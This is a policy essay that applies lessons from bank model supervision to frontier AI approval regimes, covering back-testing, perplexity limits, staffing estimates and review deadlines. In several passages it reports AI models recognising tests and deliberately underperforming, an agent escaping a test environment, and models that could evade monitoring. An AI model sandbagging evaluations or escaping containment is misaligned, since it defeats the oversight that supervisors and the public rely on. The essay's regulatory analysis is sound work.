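Examiners could still compare what a developer tells its supervisor with what it tells customers. If it advertised a model to security firms as an expert at finding software flaws but told its supervisor that the model had little ability to carry out cyberattacks, it should have to explain the difference. Examiners could also ask which decisions the framework had changed, such as delaying a release or increasing the security budget. If it had changed none, the developer might already be careful or its thresholds might be too loose, so examiners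 would have to study the thresholds too.

A bank's validators can rerun a model on the bank's own records and compare the results with actual defaults. Outside testers of AI models often have much less access. Mehta proposes a measure of adversarial testing that weights each hour by the tester's access and independence. The access factor is 1.0 for full access to the model's weights and internals, and 0.2 for the ordinary interface. Mehta calls these values illustrative placeholders, but even rough ones would make it harder for a developer to present testing with limited access as thorough.

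Access matters more for AI than for bank models. A borrower's risk does not change when a validator reviews the loan file, but Mehta notes that some AI models can recognise a test and deliberately underperform. A high score on a test of dangerous capability is therefore stronger evidence than a low one, and validators may need to examine the model's internal workings to interpret a low score.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, who would verify safety practices and report incidents. They would have access comparable to that of Anthropic's internal risk teams, which could be much better than the access the Illinois audit law guarantees. However, the plan is voluntary and Anthropic could end it.

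Lorica warns against copying credit rating agencies, which gave top grades to many shaky mortgage securities before the financial crisis while taking fees from the banks that sold them. He prefers the model of Underwriters Laboratories, which has independent standards and a long history of testing how products fail. Under an approval law, the supervisor could choose the validator, charge the developer for the work and guarantee the right to rerun tests.

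### Changes, limitations and withdrawal

Bank supervisors can measure a model change by its effect on capital. Changes to a safety framework have no comparable measure, and developers make them often. Under one simple rule, a developer could tighten a safeguard at once but would need approval to loosen one, and a change that did both would count as loosening. This would delay some sensible changes, such as dropping a test that no longer separates dangerous models from safe ones, but it would also stop a developer from lowering its standards on the day it released a model that failed them.

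Limitations suit banks because a supervisor can raise a capital requirement by any amount. AI safeguards come in larger steps, but a supervisor would still have many options. It could restrict a model to vetted customers, cut off the model's access to the internet or certain tools, slow the expansion of customer access, or ban the model's use in the developer's own research. OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 in June 2026 showed that a developer can work under such a restriction. These measures become much less effective once a developer publishes a model's weights, so any approval would have to come before publication.

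A bank that loses approval for its internal model keeps lending, but customers who rely on an AI model may have no substitute if it is withdrawn. When Anthropic disabled Mythos and Fable in June, every user lost access. An AI supervisor could make a more credible threat to withdraw approval if customers could return to the developer's previous model or keep using the new one under the restrictions in a standard framework.

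*Certified Safe* argues that a regulator with the power to order recalls is effectively an approval regulator, citing the US aviation regulator's grounding of Boeing 737-9 MAX aircraft in 2024 until inspectors could examine them. That claim is too strong, because in the EU the Commission can recall an AI model but cannot make the developer wait before releasing it.

### Basel's back-test of trading models

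Comparing forecasts with outcomes works best for banks' trading models. Each day, the bank forecasts a loss that it should exceed on only 1% of trading days, its 99% value-at-risk. After 250 trading days, or about a year, it counts the exceptions, which are the days when it lost more than the forecast. A correct model should produce an average of 2.5. Basel II sorts the count into three zones:

| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Increase in the capital multiplier | Chance for a correct model | Chance if the true exception rate is 2% |
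|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0–4 | None | 89% | 44% |
| Yellow | 5–9 | 0.40 to 0.85 | 11% | 53% |
| Red | 10 or more | 1.00 | 0.03% | 3% |

A bank's capital requirement for market risk is a multiple of its value-at-risk. The multiplier starts at three and rises to four in the red zone, so a bank in that zone has to hold a third more capital against market risk.

The last two columns, which assume that exceptions are independent, show why there is a yellow zone. A bank with six exceptions may have a bad model or bad luck. It can offer an explanation, and the supervisor may waive the increase in its multiplier if, for example, markets moved in a way that no reasonable model would have predicted. Ten exceptions are so unlikely under a correct model that the supervisor normally raises the multiplier and investigates at once.

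Even with 250 outcomes, the test is weak. A model that produces exceptions at twice the expected rate still has a 44% chance of being placed in the green zone. The test is useful because the bank makes a new forecast every day, learns the outcome a day later and can survive the errors.

### Catastrophes are too rare to back-test

An AI developer might claim that its safeguards keep the chance of a catastrophe below 0.1% a year. To test this in the same way, a supervisor would have to count catastrophes. If the true rate is p and there are n independent trials, the chance of seeing no events is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record, at the usual 95% level of confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

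(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

Showing with 95% confidence that the catastrophe rate is below 0.1% per trial would require about 3,000 trials without a catastrophe. If one trial is one developer operating for a year, ten developers would need 300 years to complete them. At 50% confidence, the requirement would still be about 700 trials. If one catastrophe occurred, the 95% requirement would rise to about 4,700 trials.

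Those figures are optimistic, because the trials are not independent and the models keep changing. Mehta notes that a technique for defeating one developer's safeguards may also work on similar systems at other companies, so ten developers with a shared weakness provide much less evidence than ten unrelated ones. A safe year with one generation of models is also weak evidence about the safety of the next generation.

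Banks have a milder form of this problem in low-default portfolios. In the earlier example of 100 borrowers with no defaults in five years, the bank has 500 borrower-years of data, which is too little to show that the annual default probability is below about 0.6%. But a bank can pool its records with other banks', and some of its borrowers will eventually default without causing the bank to fail.

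A supervisor could instead count near misses, such as AI agents escaping from a test environment. Near misses are more frequent, but to estimate the rate of catastrophes from them, the supervisor would also need to know what share become catastrophes, which is unknown. If developers had 50 escapes a year, the annual chance of catastrophe would stay below 0.1% only if fewer than one escape in 50,000 became a catastrophe. By the same rule, supporting that figure would take about 150,000 escapes without a catastrophe. Near misses are still worth counting because they reveal faults that developers can repair.

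### What a supervisor could test instead

Capabilities, security controls and compliance with procedure all produce enough outcomes to test. For capabilities, a supervisor could copy the back-test used for bank models. *Certified Safe* would require a developer to estimate how a model's capabilities will progress before it gets permission to train the model. For each of 20 tests, the developer might name a score that it is 90% sure the model will not exceed. If its forecasts were accurate and the tests were independent, the model would exceed two of these scores on average, and five or more only about 4% of the time.

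An unexpectedly capable model would exceed many of the forecasts at once, so five exceptions would not prove that the developer was a poor forecaster. They would still show that it had not foreseen how capable the model would be, and the supervisor could then require more tests during the next training run.

Testers can attack a model's filters thousands of times. If 1,000 independent attempts all fail, the success rate is probably below 0.3% per attempt. But at a rate of 0.3%, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would have a 95% chance of getting through at least once. Real attackers also invent methods that the testers did not try, so a clean result is evidence about the attacks tested and does not show that the filters are secure.

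An examiner can more easily establish whether a developer followed its own procedure. For example, the examiner could randomly sample 300 decisions that gave staff access to an unreleased model. If all 300 complied with the framework, the developer probably broke its rules in fewer than 1% of such decisions. An auditor could do the same check, but would not learn from it whether the rules were strict enough.

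| Safeguard | Why it works for banks | Does AI have this condition? | What an AI version would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum standards | Common definitions and familiar mistakes | Partly, for security and testing methods | Public standards for tests and danger thresholds |
| Proof before use | Years of data and a standard fallback | Little evidence and no fallback | Staged testing, a standard framework and a rule on internal use |
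| Use test | Wrong estimates cost the bank money | Mostly not | Checks for inconsistent claims and for decisions the framework changed |
| Independent validation | Validators can rerun the model on real data | Only if the developer grants access | Guaranteed access and a validator chosen by the supervisor |
| Approval of material changes | The effect on capital shows the size of a change | No common measure | A delay for changes that loosen a safeguard |
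| Limitations | Capital can rise by any amount | Yes, until the developer publishes the weights | Power to restrict users, tools and internal use |
| Withdrawal | The bank can keep lending | For hosted models, at a cost to users | A previous model or standard restrictions to fall back on |
| Forecasts compared with outcomes | Frequent outcomes and survivable errors | For capabilities, controls and procedure, but not catastrophes | Forecasts recorded before training and testing |

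### OpenAI's proposed limits and Anthropic's reply

Developers could agree to stop at a certain level of capability until they had better safeguards, even if nobody could calculate the chance of a catastrophe. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist suggested a measure for this purpose. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues for comparing developers' models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. It is usually reported as a logarithm:

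log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ

N is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the text, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower figure means better prediction. Researchers also call it pretraining loss because it measures the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

Pachocki proposes "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would promise not to cross until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reached a specific milestone. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which Pachocki expects transformative new capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. He also expects the main current methods of auditing models to become less reliable.

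OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, adopted the idea on 30 November. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes limiting how capable superintelligence becomes, relative to people, to keep humans in control. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the post does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would follow a breach. The proposal therefore resembles a requirement for proof before use, but it has no supervisor to judge the proof.

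OpenAI wants shared rules so that caution does not put a developer at a disadvantage. According to Constantin, the company paused training and testing of its strongest models in September after an agent escaped, and says the pause set it back against competitors. Bank supervision addresses this problem by holding competitors to the same requirements, but this works only if someone enforces them.

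Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss figures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns from feedback to solve problems and write code.

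His figures, reported in 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), imply that a limit on loss would have stopped OpenAI's GPT-4.5 before its more capable o3. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 on a combined measure of capability, against o3's 149. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5.

Kaplan also thinks developers could easily make the loss figure worse without weakening the model. A limit on pretraining would also encourage them to do more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds that Anthropic is also concerned that developers could use the time gained by a limit to find better ways of training models.

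OpenAI's own figures support the point about later training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the figures show little improvement in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although the models became far more capable. A limit on pretraining at GPT-4's level would hardly have slowed OpenAI during that period.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated that open-weight models with the same perplexity still improved about half as fast as the best open-weight models overall. If this also applied to the leading closed models, which Ivanov says is far from certain, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the pace of progress.

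Comparing different developers' models is also difficult. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. If two models predict a page equally well, but one divides it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, the second model's log-perplexity per token will be about 23% lower. A common standard could solve this by measuring loss per character on the same hidden text.

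Gaming would be harder to prevent. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) note that a very capable model that never used the letter Z would predict ordinary text badly, so it could stay within the limit. They still consider perplexity harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety argument, and would accept it as one part of a wider system.

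Kaplan's alternative is to track loss together with a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. Using several measures would make gaming harder, but it would leave more room for disagreement when they conflicted, and a supervisor would then have to decide whether a limit had been reached.

### A threshold for dangerous cyber capability

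Measuring one particular danger would avoid some of these problems. Suppose a developer's framework treats a model as dangerous once it can break into 50 of 100 simulated company networks without human help. The developer relies on ordinary filters until a model reaches that level, then verifies customers' identities and monitors their use of the model for attacks. The developer's new model scores 38, and the developer applies for approval of the framework.

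The supervisor asks why the threshold is 50. The developer provides evidence that skilled criminal groups succeed about half the time, so a model above that level could give an amateur the same ability. The examiners accept this argument but rerun the test with better tools and ten times the computing budget, because criminals would not limit themselves to the developer's budget. The model now scores 46. With only 100 networks in the test, that score could be off by about ten points either way by chance, so the true success rate may already be above 50%.

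The supervisor approves the framework with a limitation. It accepts 50% as the danger level but subtracts the ten-point margin of error, so the stronger safeguards apply from 40%. The developer may sell its model only with those safeguards. If the developer builds a test with 400 networks, the margin will fall to about five points and the safeguards will apply from 45%, just as a bank's margin of conservatism shrinks when its evidence improves.

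Nine months later, the developer has built the larger test, and its next model breaks into 62% of the networks. The developer asks to raise the danger level from 50% to 65%, because many companies have installed AI defences that the simulated networks lack. The developer may be right, but the change would also exempt its new model from the stronger safeguards. The supervisor keeps the level at 50% while outside testers examine the claim, and the developer releases the model with the stronger safeguards on.

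The testers find that the new defences reduce the success rate from 62% to 50%, but that only a third of companies have them. Across all companies, the model would succeed about 58% of the time, four percentage points below its rate in the test. The supervisor therefore raises the danger level to 54% and rejects the rest of the request. The new model still needs the stronger safeguards.

In this example, the supervisor checks the developer's reasoning, makes the test harder and prevents the developer from moving the threshold to suit a new model. It never calculates the chance of a catastrophic cyberattack. If the developer's reasoning was wrong from the start, the approval would be wrong too. For example, a model that succeeds only 20% of the time might be just as dangerous as one that succeeds more often if it could attack thousands of companies at once.

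### Approval in stages

Supporters of approval argue that a company may never run the most important test unless required to. *Certified Safe* describes an American drug company that tested a new liquid medicine in 1937 for flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not for toxicity. The medicine contained a poison that killed more than 100 people. Congress responded with a law requiring companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug.

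*Certified Safe* would require approval in stages for any model above a high computing threshold. Before training, the developer would need an authorisation covering its plans, forecasts and security measures. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release and the developer would plan an experiment to meet each one. Officials would check the results before issuing a document setting the conditions of deployment and the safeguards to maintain afterwards.

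Staged approval has clear advantages over a single decision at release. Protection against theft would be in place before the model's weights existed, and before finishing an expensive model, the developer would learn what it had to prove. Officials would also be involved before internal use, which approval at release might miss. But a developer could still use a model secretly inside the company or report its experiments dishonestly, and *Certified Safe* acknowledges both risks.

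An AI regulator could begin with an approval procedure similar to aviation's, but not with requirements proven in the same way. *Certified Safe* cites only two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010, with more than ten million flights a year. Aviation regulators can judge their requirements by the outcomes of those flights, and they know which requirements matter partly because they have investigated decades of crashes. Catastrophic AI risk lacks such outcomes, which makes the comparison with aviation less reassuring than it looks.

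### Discretion, principles and later rules

Wills offers a way to start without that list. The law would bar developers from training models above a threshold unless they submitted to supervision. Supervisors would intervene only when what they learned inside a company justified it. They could learn about a jump in capability before the public did, and companies that shared information freely could expect lighter treatment. After the attack on Hugging Face, a supervisor with this access could have asked OpenAI for its records immediately, without a subpoena.

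Wills recognises that supervisors may become too deferential to the industry, use their discretion arbitrarily or leave companies unsure how to comply. His longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, would therefore allow supervision only if the aim was important enough to justify the risks of discretion, supervision could achieve it, and no other form of regulation could. He believes frontier AI meets these conditions. The American controls of June 2026 show the danger of discretion without published criteria, but the supervisors Wills proposes would at least have regular access to the facts before they acted.

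*From Principles to Rules*, by Schuett and four co-authors, recommends that the criteria for AI developers start mostly as broad principles, such as a duty to make systems safe and secure, while regulators and outside experts closely oversee how developers comply. As knowledge improved, the regulator would replace more of the principles with specific rules. Meanwhile, developers could try different safety practices, and the law would not require methods that soon became obsolete.

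The proposal depends on regulators being better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. This is plausible. In the cyber example, the examiners could see that the developer's test was too easy without knowing in advance what the best test would be. Schuett and his colleagues also assume that developers can cope with uncertain requirements. In banking, national supervisors interpreted vague rules differently, which led the ECB to object years later to methods they had accepted. AI developers should expect some similar reversals.

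Wills's supervisors could enforce Schuett's principles, and a legislature could add formal approval for a subject once supervisors had learned what to ask for. None of this would work under a law like SB 53, which contains no principle requiring adequate safeguards and gives no official continuing access to check them.

### The false-assurance objection

Critics can object that even if each safeguard has some value, together they would make AI look safer than it is. Approval worked worst for banks' low-default portfolios, where there is little data on defaults, and there is even less data on catastrophic AI risk. A supervisor's approval could also lead customers to ask fewer questions, and developers could cite it in their defence after an accident. If the supervisor approved a bad threshold, the public might be worse off than if there had been no approval and people had stayed more suspicious.

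The German evidence strengthens this objection because banks underestimated defaults only where their estimates could reduce the capital they had to hold. An AI risk score that determined how many safeguards a developer had to pay for would create a similar incentive to underestimate risk. Examiners might then approve a method that had predicted well in the past but became less accurate once money depended on its results.

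This is a good argument against relying on a single number for a model's danger, whether Mehta's measure or perplexity. It is less persuasive against security requirements, access restrictions or a delay before a developer can loosen its rules, because none of these requires estimating the chance of catastrophe. Published frameworks can also give false assurance, because under SB 53 no official judges whether they are adequate.

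A supervisor could reduce the risk by approving only what it had examined. For example, it could report that 1,000 attempts with listed methods failed to defeat a model's filters, without calling the model safe. Legislators could specify that approval is no defence in a lawsuit, so that developers would still have a reason to look for dangers the supervisor had missed. Approvals could also expire after a few months unless the developer supplied new evidence, since the models and the methods of attacking them will have changed by then.

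## The staff, powers and time that approval would need

If approvals expired after a few months, a supervisor would need enough examiners to renew them on time. Bank supervision offers the best record of how much work this takes, because the ECB has published the length, team sizes and cost of its model investigations.

### What a bank model investigation takes

The ECB says an average investigation in TRIM, its review of approved models, lasted about 30 weeks. The team spent about 14 of those weeks at the bank. The rest were spent checking the draft report for consistency with other teams' reports and dealing with the bank's comments. The 30 weeks don't include preparation or the formal decision afterwards, so a bank waited longer for a final answer.

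| Type of model | Investigations | Supervisors per team | Outside staff per team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans to households and small firms | 85 | 4.9 | 3.9 |
| Low-default portfolios | 76 | 5.9 | 3.1 |
| Market risk | 31 | 5.3 | 2.2 |
| Counterparty risk | 8 | 7.6 | 0.8 |

The teams averaged almost nine members, and more than a third of them were outsiders, mostly consultants. If everyone worked full time during the weeks on site, one investigation took about 120 person-weeks. At 44 working weeks a year, all 200 investigations took about 550 person-years, which is equivalent to about 200 people working at any time between spring 2017 and the end of 2019. About 125 of them were supervisors. The plan had been to involve close to 100 supervisors, according to Digital Finance Analytics' *EU Defends Use of Banks’ Internal Capital Models*. The calculation overstates the effort if some team members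 worked part time, but it omits the specialists who compared the reports. GlobalCapital's *TRIM* reported that the project was expected to use 15% of the ECB's 2017 supervision budget.

Even before TRIM, the ECB and national authorities had too few model inspectors to handle banks' requests for approval. During TRIM they hired consultants and borrowed inspectors from other work, but they still had to postpone or extend some investigations for lack of staff. The shortage got worse in 2020 and 2021, partly because banks had to repair the defects that TRIM had found, and many of those repairs also needed approval.

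This pattern continued in 2025, when the ECB launched 77 model investigations. Most of them concerned changes from routine maintenance or repairs that it had ordered earlier. An AI supervisor should also expect to spend less time on first approvals than on the work that follows them.

Banks pay for all this through compulsory fees, which came to €690 million for 2025, or 0.16% of their administrative costs. The ECB spent €104.5 million on inspections at banks. If that sum covers the 77 model investigations and 163 other inspections, each cost about €435,000 on average. The true cost was higher, because national authorities pay many of the inspectors.

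### How slow approval affects what banks build

Kuiper, van den Berg and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Explainable AI in the Financial Sector*, interviewed staff at three large Dutch banks and two supervisory authorities. Staff at one authority, discussing AI in credit-risk models, said the first bank to use a new method would have to run the model in the background for three years and then allow at least a year and a half for approval. One of the banks was still using a simple statistical method with 10 to 15 variables for its mortgages. Its staff thought more advanced AI might predict defaults better but were reluctant to try it because they expected approval to take so long, both inside the bank and at the supervisor.

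The study is small and covers one country, but it indicates that slow approval can stop a firm from applying at all, an effect that waiting times alone don't measure. An AI developer might similarly keep an outdated safety test because replacing it would require months of review. Letting developers tighten safeguards without permission would help only partly, because it is often unclear whether a new test is stricter or looser than the old one.

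Queues also form when many firms have to apply at once. Under the newer market-risk rules, each trading desk needs its own approval, and *Banks fear FRTB internal model approval gridlock* reported that banks expected a backlog. The UK regulator was reportedly worried about the number of simultaneous requests. Only four banks are now known to be applying, so the queue may never form, but mainly because most banks gave up on the models, which is not a success for approval. AI developers could not drop out as easily unless the law gave them a standard framework to use instead.

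### The AI authorities in 2026

The EU's AI Office is the AI authority most like a bank supervisor. Since August it has been able to evaluate models and restrict access to them, and the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when those powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Commission had earlier told the European Parliament that 40 of the Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of european commissions ai office*).

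By comparison, in 2014 the US Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 people exclusively to each of the eight largest bank groups. At that rate, the AI Office's whole evaluation unit could cover only about two banks, yet it is responsible for every general-purpose model with systemic risk on the EU market.

The Office has found it hard to grow. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that it had more than 125 staff in 2025 and planned to hire another 35 by the end of the year. That would have brought it to about 160 people, not 140, if everyone had stayed. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reported further expansion in August 2026, but Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reported that the Commission still faced criticism in October over the pace and resourcing of enforcement. The think tank Pour Demain considers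 the Office's planned staff and budget inadequate. It recommends at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

The other authorities would need more powers as well as more staff. New York's office got its first full-time employee only in September 2026, and California's Office of Emergency Services cannot demand the evidence behind the reports it receives. CAISI, the US government's testing body, and the UK's AI Security Institute were set up to test models with developers' cooperation, not to rule on applications. They could not make a reluctant developer hand over a model, even with a large technical staff.

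### A staffing estimate

How many people would an AI supervisor need? The answer depends mainly on whether it approves only frameworks or every release as well. The bank figures give a starting point for both, with these assumptions:

- The law covers ten developers.
- Each developer's framework gets one full review a year, which takes nine reviewers 14 weeks, like the on-site part of a TRIM investigation.
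- Each developer makes two material changes to its framework a year, and each change takes four reviewers four weeks.
- Each developer has four major releases a year, and each release takes nine reviewers six weeks.
- A reviewer works 44 weeks a year, and every two reviewers need one manager, lawyer or engineer to support them.

The number of staff is then:

staff = 1.5 × (reviews per year × reviewers × weeks) / 44

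Full framework reviews take 10 × 9 × 14 = 1,260 person-weeks a year, and material changes take 20 × 4 × 4 = 320. Together they need 54 staff. Reviewing 40 releases adds 40 × 9 × 6 = 2,160 person-weeks and raises the total to 128 staff. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Staff to approve frameworks and material changes | Staff to approve every release as well |
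|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 128 |
| 20 developers instead of ten | 108 | 255 |
| Six material changes per developer instead of two | 76 | 149 |
| Seven weeks per framework review instead of 14 | 32 | 106 |
| Eight releases per developer instead of four | 54 | 201 |
| 14 weeks per release review instead of six | 54 | 226 |

The number of developers matters in both cases, and legislators control it through the computing threshold. The EU has a lower threshold than California, so it would probably need more staff for an approval law. If the supervisor approves only frameworks, the length of a full review is the next most important assumption. The frequency of changes matters less, as long as a small team can handle each one.

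If the supervisor also approves releases, its workload depends mainly on how many there are and how long each review takes. The legal definition of a major release therefore largely determines how big the authority must be. Counting every upgraded version could double the workload even if no new developer enters the market, while counting only new generations could let a developer make large improvements between them without a review.

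A supervisor with only enough teams for the average workload would often keep developers waiting. Forty releases a year would occupy five and a half teams on average. If the supervisor had six teams and releases arrived at random, standard queueing formulas imply that a developer would wait about four weeks on average for its six-week review to begin. With eight teams, it would wait less than two working days. A finance ministry might see the two extra teams as waste because they would sometimes have nothing to review, but they would cut the average delay, including the review, from about ten weeks to six. Waits would be longer than these estimates because competitors often release models close together.

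Eight teams for releases would bring the total to about 160 staff. Pour Demain recommends the same number for the AI Office, but on a different basis, because the AI Office does not approve releases.

Money is probably not the main obstacle. If each person cost €300,000 a year, including equipment and computing, 128 staff would cost about €38 million, or €3.8 million per developer. That is less than 1% of revenue even for a developer just above the $500 million revenue threshold in California's law. Heavy testing could raise computing costs well beyond this estimate, but the supervisor could require developers to supply the computing power.

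The time a review takes is harder to reduce by spending more. If a framework review followed TRIM's timetable, the final report would come after 30 weeks, and a developer with four major releases a year would have released two more models by then. The supervisor would need to shorten the 16 weeks of checking and comments, or begin its review while the developer was still writing the framework.

### Access, secure facilities and pay

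In TRIM, inspectors collected documents and data before visiting a bank, then ran their own analyses and interviewed its staff. An AI supervisor would likewise need access to the evidence that the developer's own safety team relies on, including logs of a model's outputs and written reasoning. It would also need a version of the model that does not refuse dangerous requests.

Examiners could not read all of this, so they would rely partly on the developer's summaries, and a developer could leave out awkward results. Examiners could start by reviewing how the developer manages risk, then ask for the raw records or repeat a test when a result looked surprising.

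The supervisor would have to keep much of this evidence secret, as bank supervisors do. Another body, such as a court, an inspector general or a small legislative committee, should therefore be able to read the complete file and check whether the supervisor was careful in granting approval.

Giving the supervisor access to the model creates a security problem. If the supervisor kept its own copy of an unreleased model, thieves would have a second target, probably with weaker protection than the developer's. Examiners could instead work on the developer's premises, using computers with no outside connection. The developer should not be able to record their tests, because it could then train its next model to pass them. Some tests of biological or cyber capability would also need staff with security clearances, which take time to obtain.

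The salaries a supervisor can offer may limit it more than its total budget does, because AI developers compete for the same small group of experts. Transformer reported that the AI Office had recruited people from Google, Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute, but had not filled the posts of head of its safety unit and lead scientific adviser. Applications for the adviser's post had closed the previous December. Hiring from the UK institute also doesn't increase the total number of specialists working for public bodies. A supervisor might need to pay its senior technical staff outside the normal civil-service scale, as financial regulators in some countries already do.

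Better pay would also make it easier to enforce rules on staff departures. The ECB checks whether job offers to its staff create conflicts of interest. In 2025 it temporarily barred one departing employee from taking another job, and in six other cases it used measures such as moving people to different work or cutting their access to information. A large institution can manage with such restrictions, but an AI supervisor might miss its deadline if one of only three specialists in biological testing had to stop working on a developer that had offered them a job.

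### Deadlines and what happens when the supervisor misses them

A developer needs to know how long a decision will take, but a deadline's usefulness depends on what happens if the supervisor misses it. If the model is then approved automatically, a government can weaken the law by cutting the supervisor's staff. The same cut would hold up safe models along with dangerous ones if a missed deadline counted as refusal.

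The ECB approves some routine matters by not objecting within the legal deadline. In 2025 it approved 128 operations this way, such as opening branches. In January 2026, after a six-month trial, it also adopted a faster procedure for certain securitisations, transactions in which a bank passes the risk of a group of loans to investors. Only deals with standard features qualify. The bank fills in a common template, and the ECB checks a sample afterwards.

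An AI supervisor could treat minor framework changes in the same way. For a major release, it would be safer if a missed deadline gave the developer only limited permission, to offer the model to vetted customers under the safeguards in a standard framework. The developer would earn some revenue while it waited, and the supervisor would still have a reason to finish the review. The review period should start only when the application is complete, because otherwise a developer could use it up by submitting a poor application.

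### Remedies for scarce capacity

Fees would let an AI supervisor grow with the industry. A formula based on size and risk, like the ECB's, also prevents a firm from bargaining over its bill. But fees don't guarantee staff. The Federal Reserve does not depend on Congress for its budget, yet Tarullo notes in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* that it was reported in October 2025 to be planning to cut its supervision staff by 30%. An AI law could set a minimum number of examiners per developer as well as a fee. The supervisor would also need a reserve fund, because with only ten developers paying, it could lose a large share of its budget if one left or merged with another.

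Dedicated teams that each follow one developer all year would reduce delay, because examiners who had read internal test results throughout a model's training would have less to learn when the application arrived. Covering ten developers with teams the size of the Federal Reserve's would take 150 to 200 people, more than the basic estimate for approving every release. Smaller teams could meet most of the need if they shared specialists in subjects such as cybersecurity.

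Close contact also raises the risk of capture, because examiners may come to share the firm's outlook or hope to work there. Wills suggests moving supervisors to another firm at least every five years, making them wait several years before joining a firm they have supervised, and examining the same subject at several firms at once. Five years is a long time in AI, so a supervisor of AI developers might rotate its staff every two years. Its examiners would then know each developer less well but be better able to compare them.

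Tarullo, a Harvard law professor and former Federal Reserve governor, gives a reason to doubt that such measures would be enough. He studied the three large US bank failures of spring 2023, beginning with Silicon Valley Bank, and found that supervisory shortcomings had lasted for years under appointees of both parties. He thinks bank supervision is prone to occasional serious failure even when its leaders want it to be strict. Senior officials cannot easily see whether an examiner has missed something, and the procedures they write to control examiners can discourage the judgement that supervision depends on. This problem would be at least as serious in AI, where officials have fewer agreed ways to measure good work.

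Accredited auditors could provide extra reviewers when several applications arrived together. A regulator could use them as the ECB did in TRIM, where an ECB or national official led every team and supervisors made up, on average, at least half of each team. Outsiders did most of the work on data and computer systems. The ECB required consultancy firms to separate the staff they supplied from colleagues advising banks, imposed a waiting period before related work, and checked for conflicts before each assignment. It has since brought much of this work in-house, and in 2025 it spent €37.1 million on consultants for its core tasks, about 5% of its supervisory spending.

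The same rules would be harder to apply in AI, because a testing firm may depend on developers for access, contracts or computing credits. It is therefore more important that the supervisor choose and pay the auditor itself. Auditors would shorten the queue only if the supervisor accepted their results without repeating every test. The supervisor could rerun a random sample of tests and withdraw accreditation from a firm whose results it could not reproduce.

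Secondments work best between public bodies. Some TRIM teams had a leader and members from another country, which helped supervisors apply the same standards. The EU's cybersecurity agency already supports the Commission department to which the AI Office belongs, according to Agence Europe. But secondments can move a shortage elsewhere. TRIM, for example, took inspectors away from other bank inspections. Staff on loan from AI developers would bring more recent knowledge, but they could not fairly review their employer or its competitors, which would exclude them from nearly every review. They could still help design tests or train examiners.

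Automated testing could save the most time on releases. If the supervisor had a standard set of tests, it could run them on each new version within days and give its examiners only the unexpected results. That might cut a six-week review to three weeks, which would lower the estimated total from 128 staff to 91. The supervisor would have to replace the tests often, before developers or their models learned to recognise them.

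AI can also help examiners review documents. The ECB uses language models to search and summarise them. Tarullo considers AI perhaps the best hope for dealing with supervisors' lack of expertise and the difficulty of monitoring supervisors' work. A supervisor of AI developers would face a conflict of interest that a bank supervisor does not, because the best models for reviewing a developer's evidence may come from that developer or a competitor. It could run models from several companies on the same file and have an examiner investigate any differences in their results. Models trained in similar ways may miss the same problem, so examiners would still need to read some files in full.
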